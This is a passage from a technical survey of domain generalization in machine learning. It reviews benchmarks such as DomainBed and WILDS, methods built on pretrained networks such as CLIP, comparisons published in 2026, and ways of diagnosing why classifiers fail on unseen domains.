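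Their training method, SET-COVER, makes the sets as small as possible while requiring 90% recall (the share of true cases included) for each label in each source domain. They compared it with a conformal method that includes a label if its score exceeds the threshold for any source domain. The table gives the share of unseen domains where each method reached 90% recall for every label, with the typical number of labels per set in brackets.

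| Dataset | Pooled training | Conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, 2 labels | 63% (1.0) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Satellite images, 3 labels | 8% (1.0) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Wildlife cameras, 3 labels | 71% (1.0) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

Most of the conformal method's sets on tumours contain both possible answers, which makes its 93% less impressive. SET-COVER gives a better balance but missed the target in 18% to 29% of domains. For the tumour images, each domain is one patient, and the 43 patients come from only five hospitals, so this experiment mostly tests generalization to new patients rather than new hospitals.

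### DomainBed

Most research on domain generalization uses held-out domains to compare methods, not to certify a classifier. For years these comparisons were hard to interpret because researchers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a suite that holds these fixed. They compared nine methods on its seven datasets, hiding each domain in turn. For every combination of method and hidden domain they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

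A method's settings, such as the weight of a penalty, can matter as much as the method. DomainBed therefore includes three rules for choosing settings. The first uses held-back data from the training domains, which makes sense if the target resembles them. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, which makes sense if domains are random draws from a population. The third uses the test domain itself, which shows what better choices could achieve but is not valid when the target domain is unseen.

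| Data used to choose settings | Pooled training, average accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point under any rule. Most of the drop under the second rule comes from Colored MNIST. It has only three domains, so after one is held out for testing and the rule leaves out another, only one remains to train on. Rotated MNIST and DomainNet have six domains each, and the other four datasets have four.

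With so few domains, the scores are useful for comparing methods on particular shifts, but they can't show how often a method will succeed on new domains. A classifier that does well on a dataset's one hidden domain may still fail on 95% of other domains (first row of the certification table). The assumption that domains are drawn at random is also doubtful for a list like "photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches".

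Later methods did improve on pooled training. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights over many steps of one training run to find a region where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. This raised average accuracy on five of the datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%, while the best earlier results averaged 65.3%. The paper's theorem bounds target error by the sum of the worst training loss near the chosen weights, a sampling term, and half the average divergence between the sources and the target. The divergence is 2 for domains that don't overlap, so when the sources are photos and paintings and the target is sketches, the bound exceeds 100% and doesn't explain the gain.

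Published gains can shrink when experiments are rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran pooled training with and without an information bottleneck on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. The published scores in its comparison were 56.4% with the bottleneck and 46.1% without it, a gain of 10.3 points. The reruns gave 50.3% and 49.0%, a gain of 1.3 points.

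### Shifts from real use

DomainBed's domains are partly artificial, since someone who needs to classify cartoons can label some cartoons. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose shifts arise in practice. It compares pooled training with group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. The table shows five of the datasets. The scores use different measures, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

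| Domains | Pooled training, no new domains | Pooled training, new domains | Best other method, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 wildlife cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| 5 hospitals (tumour images) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| 51 laboratory batches of cell images | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 |
| 120,084 molecular scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The three methods clearly improved results on only one of the ten datasets, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The goal is to raise accuracy for the demographic group where it is lowest. All the groups appear in the training data, so the target is one of the known domains, and min-max training has a simple guarantee in this case. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still well below pooled training's average accuracy of 92.2%.

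Koh and colleagues split the wildlife cameras and code repositories at random, so the assumption that domains are drawn at random holds by construction. Performance still fell on the held-out domains, even for code, where there were more than 5,300 training repositories. Part of that drop may be unavoidable, because a model completing code in a familiar repository can use names it has seen there, and no training method can supply the names peculiar to a new repository.

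WILDS can't show how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where it dropped. They left out real shifts they had examined that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from different locations.

### Large pretrained models

Recent methods start from networks such as CLIP, which was trained on at least 400 million examples to match images with captions. Those examples may have included sketches and cartoons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights, although the test domain is supposed to be unseen.

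Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how much methods depend on pretraining. Before any further training, they computed each test image's *alignment*, which is how closely the network's representation of the image matched its representation of the correct label. They removed images with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and the few with very high alignment, which often contained the label as text. They then split the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. The table gives average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets.

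| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Pooled training made the network worse on average, probably because it overwrote useful features. CLIPood and MIRO keep the network close to its pretrained state, and they beat pooled training by more than ten points overall. So the old finding that nothing clearly beats pooled training no longer holds when training starts from a network like CLIP. CORAL, which aligns the sources with one another, scored 65.0% and gave no such gain.

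These results provide little evidence about guarantees for unseen domains. The best methods do well mainly where pretraining had already connected image and label. This alignment predicted success much better than the presence of a similar image in the pretraining data. A hospital whose measurements never appeared on the web therefore can't expect the same benefit. In terms of the theory, the pretraining data act as a huge additional source domain, and nobody has described how it relates to the target.

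### Comparisons from 2026

Newer comparisons outside image recognition give a similar but less uniform picture. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared pooled training with eight specialised methods and chose all settings with source data. These are the average accuracies on unseen domains, with all available inputs:

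| Task | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the last row better than the first or third. But the third column makes the specialised methods look better than they are, because it reports the best one chosen after the test, and the best one varies by task. One method had the best average on kitchen videos with sound but came last on motor faults, below pooled training. Someone with a new task couldn't tell from these results which method to use.

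*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. The experiments tested 13 training objectives on new datasets and new phone positions, such as the shin instead of the waist. Few objectives consistently beat pooled training. Changes to the network's architecture gave the clearest gains of any single component, and some combinations of components gave larger gains than their individual gains added together.

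These shifts are also far too large for distance bounds to be useful. In their measurements, a simple classifier could tell two phone positions apart so well that the estimated distance d averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound on target error adds d to the source error, so it is above 91%.

On DomainNet, a large image dataset, *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) found that no method it compared differed from pooled training by more than 1.06 points.

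### Whether benchmarks contain the right shifts

Pooled training should do badly when a spurious feature is misleading in the target domain, but most benchmarks may contain few such features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how images look but probably not how they should be labeled. If so, methods that give up source accuracy to avoid unstable features have little to gain on these datasets.

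A dataset with a misleading feature may still not test whether a method relies on it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added training domains to Colored MNIST, where colour points to the wrong class in the test domain. When the colour pattern in the added domain matched the original training domains, accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the typical level. When the pattern was reversed, as in the test domain, most of that gap disappeared. A benchmark therefore tests the worst case only if no source domain shows the reversal, and in real data researchers rarely know which features might reverse.

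### Separating the reasons for failure

The theorems guarantee low target error only if their condition holds, training finds the predictor they describe, and there are enough domains. A poor benchmark score shows that at least one of these requirements wasn't met, but not which one. Pretraining or an easy target can produce a good score even when the condition fails, so a good score doesn't confirm that it holds.

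Many bounds require a universal predictor, meaning one that works well on every domain. When target labels are available, training on all domains together shows whether the network can represent one. In Teterwak and colleagues' experiments, this training reached 92.4% accuracy on TerraIncognita, while the best method without target data reached 58.5%. A good universal predictor therefore exists, but the methods failed to learn it from the source domains. On DomainNet's poorly aligned images, training on all domains reached only 48.8%, against 33.9% for the best other method, so much of the error there would remain even if generalization were perfect.

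*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) diagnoses errors more closely by dividing a network into an encoder and a final layer, which predicts the label from the encoder's features. It keeps the encoder fixed and refits the final layer with labels from the test domains. Suppose a network has an error of 30% at a new hospital. Refitting the final layer on that hospital alone lowers the error to 8%, and refitting it on all hospitals together lowers it to 12%. The features are then good enough for a single final layer to work at nearly every hospital, and most of the error comes from a final layer that fits only the source hospitals. If refitting on the new hospital left the error at 28%, most of the error would come from the encoder.

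The main cause of error varied with the dataset, the method, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the features look alike across the two training domains but not in the test domain. Training had achieved its aim on those two domains, so the more likely problem is that they were too few or too similar. In an experiment by Wang, Wu and Zhang, accuracy rose when they added more varied domains, which supports this explanation.

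On the tumour images, some methods did make features similar across all hospitals, including the unseen one, but the features became less useful for recognising tumours there. The problem was the aim itself, because matching features across hospitals doesn't ensure low error, as the theory of distance bounds also implies. More domains or better optimization would not necessarily help.

In the WILDS results, CORAL had a smaller gap between familiar and new domains than pooled training did on seven of nine datasets, but it had lower accuracy on new domains on seven of nine. A smaller gap alone is weak evidence of better generalization, because a model that does badly everywhere also has a small gap. CORAL's penalty seems to have prevented the network from fitting the sources well. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) kept the same penalty and changed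 only the optimization, so that training reduces the penalty only as far as this doesn't interfere with fitting the sources. Performance on new domains improved significantly for CORAL and two other penalties, so poor optimization was responsible for part of the original failure.

Training can also fail because of how settings are chosen. On Colored MNIST, IRM averaged 51.8% over the three test domains when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings with source data, about the same as pooled training. When they chose settings with the test domain instead, IRM reached 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. The better IRM networks were among the 20 candidates, but others had higher source accuracy. Napoli and Borin found the same problem on a larger scale. Choosing among saved versions of a network by source accuracy achieved 53% of the gain possible with target labels on new datasets, and only 26%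 on new phone positions.

None of these experiments varies all three factors on one real dataset, but the wildlife camera data in WILDS would allow it. Researchers could increase the number of training cameras while keeping the number of photographs fixed, and repeat this with and without Sener and Koltun's optimization. Each time, they could refit the final layer on data from the test cameras to see whether the features still allow a single rule to work at every location.
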